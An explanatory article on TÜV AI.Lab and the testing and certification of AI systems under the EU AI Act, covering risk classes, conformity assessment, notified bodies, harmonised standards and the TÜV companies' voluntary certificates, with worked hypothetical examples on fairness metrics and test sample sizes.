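# TÜV AI.Lab and the testing of AI systems under the EU AI Act

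## What is TÜV AI.Lab, and what does the AI Act ask of testing bodies?

TÜV AI.Lab is a Berlin company that develops criteria and test methods for artificial intelligence systems. It belongs to five German testing and certification groups that share the name TÜV, short for Technischer Überwachungsverein (technical inspection association). It bases its work mainly on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union law that sets requirements for AI systems and models according to their risk. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, and those that matter most to testing companies have not yet taken effect.

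Today's TÜV companies are private businesses. Germans know them best for the roadworthiness test that a car has to pass every two years, but Juergens (2026), in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, also describes inspectors who throw hailstones at solar panels, expose batteries to extreme heat and drive over charging cables to see how much crushing they withstand. AI interests these companies partly because it is now built into equipment they already inspect, and partly because a law that requires independent checks brings them customers. The AI-written summary that the weekly Die Zeit prints with the article describes the business as lucrative. How lucrative it is depends on how often the AI Act requires an outside tester, which is less often than that description suggests.

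### The lab, its owners and its near-namesakes

TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen founded the lab as a joint venture in October 2023, according to *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a profile on the website of EUSAiR, a European project in which the lab is a partner. The profile still listed the same five companies in July 2026, so the ownership has probably not changed, although a transfer of shares would appear first in the German commercial register.

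The company is small, with 11 to 50 staff according to a copy of its company profile on the website Populer, which is a weak source. Its stated aims are to translate the legal requirements for AI into practice and to make Europe a "hotspot for safe and trustworthy AI". EUSAiR lists more concrete aims: quantifiable conformity criteria, suitable test methods and contributions to technical standards. The company profile also lists support for the TÜV companies in safety-critical fields such as vehicles, medicine and robotics.

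Franziska Weindauer, the chief executive of TÜV AI.Lab, previously worked in digital policy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Franziska Weindauer* lists a background in European studies and earlier posts as senior adviser on digital policy in the German Federal Chancellery, head of policy at the digital industry association Bitkom, and adviser to a member of the European Parliament.

The lab prepares methods and does not appear to issue certificates. Certification is not among its published tasks, and the TÜV companies themselves will run the joint AI certification programme that goes into regular operation in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (November 2026). The lab could not carry out assessments under the AI Act unless a national authority first designated it, and nothing suggests that it has sought designation. Voluntary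 certification, a paid independent check that no law requires, needs no designation, so it seems to be the owners' choice that the lab does not offer it.

TÜV AI.Lab is easy to confuse with TÜV-Verband, the association that represents the TÜV companies in politics. The association's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), gives its goal as a workable interpretation of the AI Act with the highest possible level of protection, especially for high-risk systems. More protection usually means more work for testers, so the association is an interested party when it comments on the law.

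TÜV AUSTRIA is a separate Austrian firm and not among the lab's owners, so certificates from its joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, do not come from the Berlin lab or its owners. TÜV AUSTRIA developed its own framework for certifying AI in a research cooperation with the university JKU and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg. Its *The Seal of Quality for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented TRUSTIFAI in July 2023, a few months before the German lab existed. TRUSTIFAI was already offering certification in September 2026, according to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI*.

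### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act regulates applications of AI, not the technology itself. *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, a set of slides from the lab (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024), summarises the Act as four risk classes plus separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

The law bans practices in the top tier outright. Since 2 December 2026, these include offering systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that is the system's purpose or the provider has not taken adequate safeguards against it. High-risk systems form the next tier and may be sold only if they meet strict requirements. Systems in the third tier are subject to transparency duties, such as marking artificially generated content. The law requires very little of all other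 systems.

Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I and already needs a third-party assessment.

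In July 2026 the EU narrowed the product route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, limits the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The same law moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not directly apply. The TÜV companies have always inspected machines, so this change takes an area of work under the AI Act away from them.

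### From requirements to CE marking

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells it or puts it into service. It runs in this order:

1. The provider, meaning the company that markets the system under its own name, builds it to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. They cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system for the company itself.
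2. The provider writes the technical documentation. This has to demonstrate compliance and give authorities and testing bodies enough information to check it, and it includes a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form once the European Commission has drawn one up.
3. Either the provider or an outside body assesses the system. Under internal control, which Annex VI describes, the provider checks its own quality management and its own documentation, and confirms that the development process matches what the documents describe. Under Annex VII an outside body examines the quality management system and the documentation.
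4. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity.
5. The provider affixes the CE marking, and the system may go on the market.

TÜV SÜD notes in a description of its services that the manufacturer remains responsible for the last two steps even when an outside body has done the assessment. A CE marking is therefore a statement by the manufacturer rather than a seal from the tester. The guide *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment* warns that a provider cannot produce the evidence during the assessment, which only shows whether the earlier work was done.

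The German technology association VDE explains that a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance. This exception matters for systems that providers expect to retrain.

### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines whether the third step involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law.

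In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers follow the internal control procedure, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (text reprinted by SpringLex). According to Recital 125 of the AI Act, the law limits third-party assessment, at least in an initial phase, because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and the risks here are of a different nature. TÜV SÜD's description of its services states that AI products in higher risk classes must have a notified body verify their conformity, but this applies only to some high-risk systems and not to most uses in Annex III.

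Biometrics is the exception. A provider that has applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that bring a presumption of conformity), or common specifications in their place, may choose between internal control and a notified body, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. If it has not fully applied them, or they do not exist, it must use a notified body. Late standards therefore mean more work for testers, at least in this area. The provider can normally choose any notified body. However, if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes that role, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*, so some of the most sensitive biometric systems are outside the private testing market.

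Under the amended Article 43 (reprinted with the rest of the amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. That assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements and the quality management system. A manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because the product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards do without one, they can still do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

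A program that screens CVs and ranks applicants, for example, is high-risk because Annex III covers employment. The provider has to manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document the system and design it so that a recruiter can oversee it. Under the amended law, the provider may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias if synthetic or anonymised data is not sufficient and if it deletes the sensitive data afterwards. The provider then assesses the system's compliance itself, signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking. No outside body has to examine the program before it is used, so a TÜV company can be involved only if the provider or a customer wants a voluntary check.

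Software in a medical device that flags suspected strokes on brain scans is high-risk by the product route, because such diagnostic software normally already needs a notified body under EU medical device law and its failure could endanger a patient. The manufacturer goes through the medical device procedure, and the notified body examines the AI requirements as part of it. Under Annex VII, that body can see the data sets, demand further tests or run its own, and get access to the trained model if nothing else suffices. An AI feature in the same device that only arranges the display more conveniently would not be a safety component.

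So the two systems face largely the same requirements but differ in who checks them. The law requires the maker of the stroke software to use an outside testing body, while a testing company would have to persuade the maker of the CV program to hire it.

Article 31 also sets conditions for notified bodies. They must be independent of the provider and its competitors. They may not take part in developing or marketing high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. They need permanent staff with experience of AI and data, and enough competence of their own to judge work they contract out. A new Annex XIV divides designations by type, with codes for the product law concerned, for three kinds of biometric system, and for the technology, such as machine learning on text, images or structured data. A body may assess only the types in its designation.

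### The position in December 2026

No provider has to do any of this for a high-risk system yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties for AI in products under Annex I now apply from 2 August 2028. The Official Journal text attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to delays in standards and in national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. Systems on the market before these dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

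Germany passed its implementing law in the same weeks. Its central part is the KI-MIG, the law on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI. The Bundestag adopted it on 11 June and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), and it took effect on 29 July. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks, the default market surveillance authority, the central contact point and the complaints office. Financial supervisors and the existing product authorities remain responsible for their own fields. An independent chamber within the agency oversees systems for law enforcement, migration and justice, including biometric ones, except where authorities of the federal states are responsible. The chamber may therefore one day have to do the work of a notified body.

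Section 3 of the law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), leaves the choice of notified bodies to the authorities that already notify testing bodies under each product law, rather than to the Bundesnetzagentur. For biometrics, the BSI, the federal office for information security, decides for now, while the national accreditation body DAkkS assesses the applicants. If an authority finds an applicant fit, it authorises the applicant to carry out assessments and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026) welcomed the central role of the Bundesnetzagentur and called for a rapid build-up of the notification process, on which the association's members depend for access to this market.

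No TÜV company appears to hold a designation under the AI Act yet, though the evidence is indirect. TÜV SÜD, in an undated description of its services, calls the designation procedures "still ongoing". Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in May 2026 that the procedures could begin only after further implementing acts at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. Germany has since adopted its national law. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reported in 2026 that DEKRA, a competing German testing group, was the first body with accreditation for high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation confirms a body's competence, but it is not yet designation. A designation would appear in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies.

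Under the amended Article 43, bodies already notified under the law for medical devices or other regulated products may also assess the AI requirements, provided that their notification procedure covered the AI Act's rules on independence and competence. TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland are already notified for medical devices. Such bodies must apply for their own AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. Allowing them to assess AI systems before they are designated is hard to reconcile with Annex XIV, which reserves conformity assessments to bodies designated under the AI Act. Even so, the TÜV companies' first compulsory AI work will probably come from manufacturers who are already their customers.

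## How does the lab turn legal requirements into testable criteria, and with whom?

Before a TÜV company can assess an AI system, it has to know what counts as a pass, and the AI Act does not specify this. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Neither article gives a threshold. A car inspector can compare measured braking force with a minimum value, but no such value exists for a program that ranks job applicants. Juergens describes the lab's task as working out how to tell whether an AI deserves trust.

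Thresholds should vary by system, since an error rate that is tolerable in exam grading may be dangerous in stroke detection. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, note that many of the Act's provisions depend on context and need interpretation case by case.

Weindauer and von Janowski also point out that testers lack established methods and metrics in many areas of AI testing and have few statistics from earlier assessments. Providers often update their systems, so the systems need continuous monitoring and some recertification. Weindauer and von Janowski even say that nobody can calculate failure probabilities for AI models. That is a little too strong, because a tester can measure an error rate on a sample, although the rate holds only for cases that resemble the sample.

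### From legal requirement to evidence

Testers usually deal with a vague requirement by breaking it down. They turn the legal text into criteria, which are statements specific enough to be true or false of a given system. Each criterion needs an indicator that someone can measure or observe, and each indicator needs a test method that produces evidence another person can check.

Buscemi and colleagues, who work at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, sorted all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into eleven groups and assigned verification methods to each. The methods are either tests, which measure how a system behaves, or controls, which check procedures, documents and safeguards. By a count of their tables, only 13 of the 66 methods are tests. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over from the system at any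 time. Much of what people call AI testing would therefore consist of checking what a company has done and documented.

### Fairness as an example

On 19 September 2024 the lab held a session for small and medium-sized companies at DIN, the German standards body. The last agenda item was the technical testing of fairness requirements. The published slides contain no method for such testing, so the case below is invented and does not show the lab's own procedure.

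| Step | Invented case: a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Article 10: examine the data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and take appropriate measures |
| Criterion | The tool does not disadvantage applicants because of their sex |
| Indicator | Difference and ratio between the shortlisting rates of men and women |
| Test method | Run the finished version on applications from people whose sex is known |
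| Evidence | Report with the version tested, the origin of the applications, the limit set in advance and the reasons for it |

Suppose the test set contains applications from 500 men and 500 women, and the tool shortlists 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%). The gap between the two rates is 12 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 18/30, or 0.6.

This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not settle whether the provider complies with the Act. US employment guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and the tool would fail by that rule. Neither the AI Act nor the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues contains a comparable figure. Under the mapping, the assessor verifies that the provider has applied fairness metrics across protected groups, but no metric or acceptable result is specified.

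The choice of metric can change the finding. Suppose that 200 of the men and 120 of the women are qualified for the job, and that the tool shortlists only qualified people. Its shortlist of 150 men and 90 women then includes 75% of the qualified applicants of each sex. The tool favours men when shortlisting rates are compared across all applicants, but it gives qualified men and women the same chance.

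The second metric only helps if the provider knows who is qualified. *Ist deine KI fair?*, a teaching poster from the Alexander von Humboldt Institut für Internet und Gesellschaft, illustrates the problem with an invented company that automates its hiring. The poster counts a prediction as correct if it matches the company's own decision to hire or reject. If the company used to undervalue women, a tool that copies its decisions will look accurate, and perhaps fair as well.

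With 50 applicants in each group instead of 500, a gap of at least 12 points would arise by chance in roughly one comparison out of five, even if the tool treated both groups alike. A real gap can also be lawful, because EU equality law allows a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Requiring a lorry driver to hold a lorry licence would meet that test.

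A ratio of 1.0 would not prove compliance either. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.0 but be useless. Equal rates for men and women could also hide a gap that affects only older women.

A tester can reasonably ask for a metric that fits the use, a limit the provider set before the test, and a record of what the provider did about the result. For a hiring tool, the provider makes all of these choices and also judges them itself.

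Some technical documents narrow the choices. DIN's *Behandlung von unerwünschtem Bias bei Klassifizierungs- und Regressionsaufgaben des maschinellen Lernens* (2025) is the German edition of an international specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning. DIN's *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector* (2025) covers finance. Neither is a harmonised standard, so following them gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

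### The AI Act Risk Navigator

Article 10 binds the provider only if the system is high-risk, and many companies are unsure whether theirs is. For these companies, the lab built the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool that sorts AI systems and models into the Act's risk classes. In September, TÜV SÜD (2025) announced a version on its own site. Users answer multiple-choice questions accompanied by references to the legal text, then learn their system's risk class and the requirements that follow.

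The underlying logic is probably close to a decision tree that Weindauer and von Janowski used as an exercise at DIN, for systems that the Act does not ban. It begins with the area of use:

- If neither Annex I nor Annex III covers the area, the user checks whether the system deals directly with people, generates content that nobody revises, or recognises emotions. Any of these brings transparency duties. Otherwise the risk is minimal.
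- If one of the annexes covers the area, the user checks whether the system has only an assisting function, which can take it out of the high-risk tier.
- If it remains high-risk, the annex determines whether the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment.

"Assisting function" is shorthand for the Act's four exceptions for Annex III systems. They cover a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepares an assessment. The provider of the hiring tool could not claim an exception on the grounds that ranking applicants only prepares the recruiter's decision, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The slides list the exceptions without this limit, though they describe the tree as a simple heuristic,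 and the Navigator may well include a question about profiling.

Nobody checks the answers that users give. The result depends on how accurately they describe the system's purpose, and a company has some incentive to understate it. TÜV SÜD states that the tool does not replace a legal evaluation. A company that wrongly concludes that it is exempt still has all the duties of a high-risk provider, and breaches can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Results from before the amendments of July 2026 may also be out of date. Even a correct classification shows only which requirements apply, not whether the system meets them.

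### MISSION KI

The lab developed its most concrete published result with partners, and it concerns systems below the high-risk threshold. MISSION KI was a German federal initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025. The national academy acatech carried it out with funding from the federal digital ministry, according to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The initiative originally planned to define a voluntary quality seal for AI, according to an announcement on the science news service idw.

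The lab worked with five partners on a standard that turns the legal requirements into testable criteria. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* lists them as PwC Germany, VDE, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, CertifAI and Fraunhofer IAIS itself, a research institute that acted as scientific partner. They presented a first version in October 2024, according to eco, the German internet industry association. The finished standard followed on 26 November 2025, together with an open-source digital testing portal.

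The standard has six quality dimensions: data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability, and AI-specific cybersecurity. The partners broke down each dimension using a method called VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables). Non-discrimination, for example, has three criteria: avoidance of unjustified distortions, accessibility, and participation of those affected. Each criterion has indicators, and each indicator has observables that an assessor can grade.

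The assessment begins with a description of the system and its purpose. The company then analyses the system's protection needs, that is, how much harm could result if it failed in a given respect, and rates each need as high, moderate or low. Non-discrimination matters little in a system that optimises power distribution, so the company can largely set it aside, but it always assesses reliability. Next the company grades each observable from A to D, where D means that the system does not meet the requirement, and supports the grades with documents and technical tests. The system passes if the combined grade for every criterion reaches the level that the protection need requires, which is an A for a high need.

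According to the OECD entry, a pass is a plausibility check, and the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. The result applies to one version of the system and lapses if the purpose changes, conditions shift substantially or the provider makes significant modifications. Outside validation is optional. The company also rates its own protection needs, so a company that underestimates them faces an easier test.

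It is hard to judge whether the method works in practice, because there seem to be no published pilot results. The OECD catalogue lists no use cases, and VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the press release for the launch, does not mention how many systems the partners assessed. Evidence on whether two assessors give the same system the same grades would be especially useful. VDE already sells support with the standard, and its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) lists an introductory workshop, a joint assessment with the customer, and a final report.

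The lab's share in the standard is also unclear, since the partners describe it as joint work. The main parts of the standard came from elsewhere, as its catalogue of criteria draws on a specification by VDE, a set of criteria for AI cloud services from the BSI and an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer. The Fraunhofer catalogue already had six similar dimensions, which *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) lists as fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. According to VDE, its specification, which uses the VCIO method, came out of work with Bosch, SAP, BASF, Siemens and TÜV SÜD, which is one of the lab's owners.

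### EUSAiR

The European project EUSAiR prepares for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. The lab contributes to operational requirements and compliance standards in two tasks of the project's third work package. EUSAiR lists four people from the lab, including Weindauer, von Janowski and AI solution architect Leonie Löbenberg, but it lists no finished results.

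This work could matter more for high-risk systems than MISSION KI does. A company that leaves a sandbox receives a report on what it did there. The AI Act requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take this report into account favourably, to speed up the conformity assessment. If sandboxes across Europe adopt common requirements, these will influence what assessors later accept as evidence. So far there is no sign of how much of this the lab has written.

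### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards can give a provider legal certainty, which neither MISSION KI nor EUSAiR can. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write these standards for the AI Act, according to the JRC, the Commission's research service. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts draft a text and try to reach consensus. National standards bodies, such as DIN, then collect comments in a public enquiry. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether the published standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

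The committee is well behind schedule. In a newsletter on the delays, Adam Leon Smith blames the need for a large group to agree and the novelty of the task, since the Commission wants standards in areas where no state of the art exists. The lab described much the same difficulty at DIN.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

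By December 2026, one standard appears to have completed the process from drafting to citation in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, on quality management systems, in July, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. Following the standard does not show that a particular system is accurate or fair, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

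Other standards are still in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of EN 18228, went out for enquiry in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on cybersecurity, is dated July. The provider of the hypothetical hiring tool can therefore now rely on a harmonised standard for its quality management, but apparently not yet for its fairness test.

The lab's role in developing standards is hard to establish. It says it actively supports this work but does not name a document or a working group. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page on EN 18286, lists a German convenor, Christian Grafenauer, and does not mention the lab. The omission is weak evidence that the lab was not involved, because most of the work happens out of public view. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub writes that, until recently, following it at all required access to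 committee meetings or piecing together minutes and draft programmes. The lab may have contributed a good deal through DIN without this appearing in the public record.

### Who writes the standards

Critics object that companies and testing firms have too much influence in this process. Committee work takes a lot of time, and the organizations that can pay staff to do it mostly have money at stake. Manufacturers benefit from requirements that are easy to meet, while testing firms, including the TÜV companies, benefit from detailed ones that are hard to verify without help. The stakes are also partly political, since a standard for measuring bias also influences how much bias the law will tolerate. In January 2025 an outside group questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts in JTC 21, and the matter later became a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

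Defenders reply that a standard needs people who know what is testable, and that other interests also have a say. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC has worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements on consumer protection. The public enquiry and the Commission's review give outsiders further chances to object.

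This reply is fairly convincing for EN 18286. It is weaker for the drafts that went to the small group, because limiting the group to experts who were already active does not correct an imbalance among them. The law firm CMS reports that supporters see the public enquiry as a sufficient safeguard, while some of the drafters expect the shortened process to do serious harm. The accelerated drafts deal with trustworthiness, data sets and bias, so they are the most likely to determine what a fairness test has to show.

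## What do the TÜV certificates for AI check, and how far can they be trusted?

The provider of a CV-screening program is not legally required to use an outside tester, so a TÜV company can only sell it a voluntary check. The TÜV companies presented a joint programme for such customers on 26 November 2026 at their AI conference in Berlin, and regular operation begins in 2027. This is slightly late, as TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* had announced in September that the programme would be available from the end of 2026.

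*TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) reports that TÜV AI.Lab developed the procedures. The three certificates are called AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance. Companies can choose each one separately, and the evidence they must supply depends on how they use the system and how risky that use is.

### The three certificates

To see how the certificates differ, suppose a company sells an assistant that answers families' questions about care for an elderly relative, such as which benefits they can claim and by what date. It only gives information, and no authority uses it to decide who receives a benefit, so it is probably not high-risk. The final criteria are still to come, so the details below are guesses at what a tester might look at.

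AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk tier, and the tester has to confirm that a system is outside it. For the care assistant, a tester might ask whether the provider has described the assistant's purpose, knows where its information comes from and tells families that they are dealing with a machine. Basic requirements have to fit very different products, so a pass would probably show little about the harm that bad care advice can do. The MISSION KI standard, which the lab helped to write, also covers systems below the high-risk tier, but it is unclear whether AI Core Check builds on it.

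For AI Risk Coverage, the tester assesses the risks of a specific use and checks, through documents and on-site visits, how the provider limits them. The care assistant could, for example, give a wrong deadline and cause a family to lose months of benefits. The provider could show a risk analysis, a procedure for updating the assistant when the law changes, and a rule that a human adviser takes over unclear cases. On site, the tester can see whether advisers take over those cases.

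According to *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), a product can earn a certificate either by meeting verifiable requirements or by coming out of a structured process with effective quality assurance. AI Risk Coverage seems to rest mostly on the process. A provider could have every safeguard in place and still not know how often its assistant is wrong.

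AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system handles unexpected inputs. A tester could give the care assistant misspelt questions, questions in dialect, or questions that confuse two benefits. If the tester asks 300 of these and finds no wrong answer, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual confidence level of 95%. If families ask 10,000 such questions a month, that could mean up to about 100 wrong answers.

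Because the tests cover only selected properties, a system could pass on robustness without being tested for fairness. Hesse does not report who selects the properties. If the provider does, it can leave out those on which it expects to do badly. It is unclear whether a company that buys only AI Assurance goes through the document and on-site checks of AI Risk Coverage. The tests are described as additional, which suggests that it does, but companies can choose freely among the certificates, which suggests that it may not.

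AI Assurance should still be the most informative of the three, because it is the only one for which Hesse describes tests of the system's behaviour. How much a buyer learns from it depends on what they get to see. Joachim Bühler, the managing director of TÜV-Verband, says that anyone who uses AI in a factory or relies on it in care advice must know what it can do under those conditions and where its limits lie. That is a good standard, but a buyer who sees only a seal on a website cannot meet it. They would need the test report, or at least a list of the properties tested and the results.

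### The pilots

The partners in the trial were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police and CoPilot Pflege ("care co-pilot"). TÜV-Verband says the pilot phase was completed successfully.

It is hard to tell what this success consists of, because Hesse names the partners but not the systems they submitted, the certificates they sought or the results, and no test report seems to be public. CoPilot Pflege's system probably has to do with care advice, given its name and Bühler's remark. The purpose of the police system is harder to guess. Annex III of the AI Act covers law enforcement but lists only certain uses as high-risk. A tool that only transcribes recordings would probably not be high-risk, but one that evaluates the reliability of evidence would be, which would put it outside the scope of AI Core Check.

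Experience from the pilots is supposed to shape the final criteria, so the partners' assessment was not quite the one customers will buy in 2027. "Successful" may only mean that the testers were able to carry out the procedure. Trying out the procedure is a sensible use of a pilot, but it doesn't show that the certificates separate good systems from bad ones.

Even if all three systems passed, that would be weak evidence, since the systems could be good or the assessment could be lenient. A more convincing trial would give testers a system with planted faults and count how many they find. Since several TÜV companies will issue the same certificate, two of them could also assess the same system independently to see whether they agree.

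### Voluntary certification and conformity assessment

In the joint programme, unlike in a conformity assessment, the TÜV companies set the criteria and the customer decides whether to apply and for what. A company that fails can normally still sell its product and has no obvious reason to disclose the failure, so the public will mostly see passes. If there is no certificate, a buyer cannot tell whether the company failed or never applied.

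A voluntary certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. If the provider of the hiring tool obtained an AI Assurance certificate in 2027, it would still have to carry out its own conformity assessment once its duties apply in December 2027. The provider could include the test results in its technical documentation. A market surveillance authority might find them persuasive but would not have to accept them.

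The certificate could do some harm if buyers mistake it for proof that a high-risk system is legal. "TÜV-certified" sounds official to most Germans, so a seal for a high-risk system should come with a clear statement that it does not replace the conformity assessment.

The comparison is more favourable for systems below the high-risk threshold, because the law requires no tests of them, as TÜV SÜD points out in promoting its own test mark. Without a voluntary check of the care assistant, there would usually be only the provider's word to go on, and even a fairly basic outside check is likely to improve on that.

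### Updates to a certified system

The care assistant might run on a large language model from another company. If that company replaces the model, the assistant's answers can change even though its provider has changed nothing. The results from the 300 test questions then apply only to a version that is no longer in use.

If a notified body has assessed a system under Annex VII, the AI Act requires the provider to report changes that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the changes require a new assessment. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may run further tests. Its certificates last at most five years for products under Annex I and four years for systems under Annex III.

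None of these rules applies to a voluntary certificate, so the TÜV companies have to write their own. Hesse mentions neither a period of validity nor a procedure for updates. The certificate could state which version was tested, and the provider could report every change of model. The tester could then rerun the automated tests, which takes little effort once they exist, and repeat the on-site checks only if the use or the safeguards have changed. Without an arrangement of this kind, a certificate for a product like the care assistant could be out of date within months.

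### Other TÜV seals for AI

AI can also be "TÜV-tested" outside the joint programme. TÜV SÜD, one of the lab's owners, has developed its own test mark for low-risk systems. The first uses include driverless transport vehicles in warehouses and algorithms that control automatic sliding doors to save energy. *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) sets out the public requirements for a seal from TÜV Saarland, which is not one of the lab's owners. The test for this seal is oriented towards the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI.

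The Austrian scheme, TRUSTED AI, competes more openly with the joint programme. Ten days after TÜV-Verband's September announcement, the head of TRUSTIFAI said in a press release from TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners that companies do not need to wait for future certification programmes.

| Seal | What the tester looks at |
|---|---|
| Joint programme of the TÜV companies | Basic requirements, the risks of a concrete use, or selected properties, depending on the certificate |
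| TÜV SÜD's mark for low-risk AI | Energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety, with a test programme for each application |
| TÜV Saarland's seal | Among other things, whether the product is an AI system at all, whether it avoids banned practices, and transparency |
| TÜV AUSTRIA's TRUSTED AI | Documents, interviews, the machine-learning components and protection against manipulation |

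These checks differ greatly in what they demand. The law already requires every provider to avoid banned practices, for instance, whereas an inspection of the machine-learning components can reveal faults the provider did not know about. A buyer who sees a TÜV seal on an AI product therefore has to find out which company issued it and under which scheme, and, for the joint programme, which of the three certificates it is.

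### The forsa survey

TÜV-Verband supports the case for its members' programme with a survey that the polling institute forsa conducted for the association's 2026 AI study. Hesse reports that forsa questioned a representative sample of 1,009 people aged 16 and over. Of these, 90% think AI carries risks that nobody can currently gauge, and 73% consider voluntary certification and quality seals from independent bodies important. When asked whom they trust most to check AI safety, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose the manufacturers.

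With a sample of this size, the margin of error is at most about three percentage points, so the gap between testers and manufacturers is too large to be due to chance. However, the association has an interest in the result because its members sell the checks that respondents say they want. The survey also measures demand for these checks, not how well they work. People can value a seal without knowing what it covers, and their trust in testing organisations probably comes more from the testing of cars and lifts than from any experience with tested AI.

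In September, TÜV-Verband cited a figure of 79% for Germans who fear incalculable risks from AI. The 11-point difference between the two figures is not evidence of a rise, because the questions appear to differ, and a person can see a risk without fearing it.

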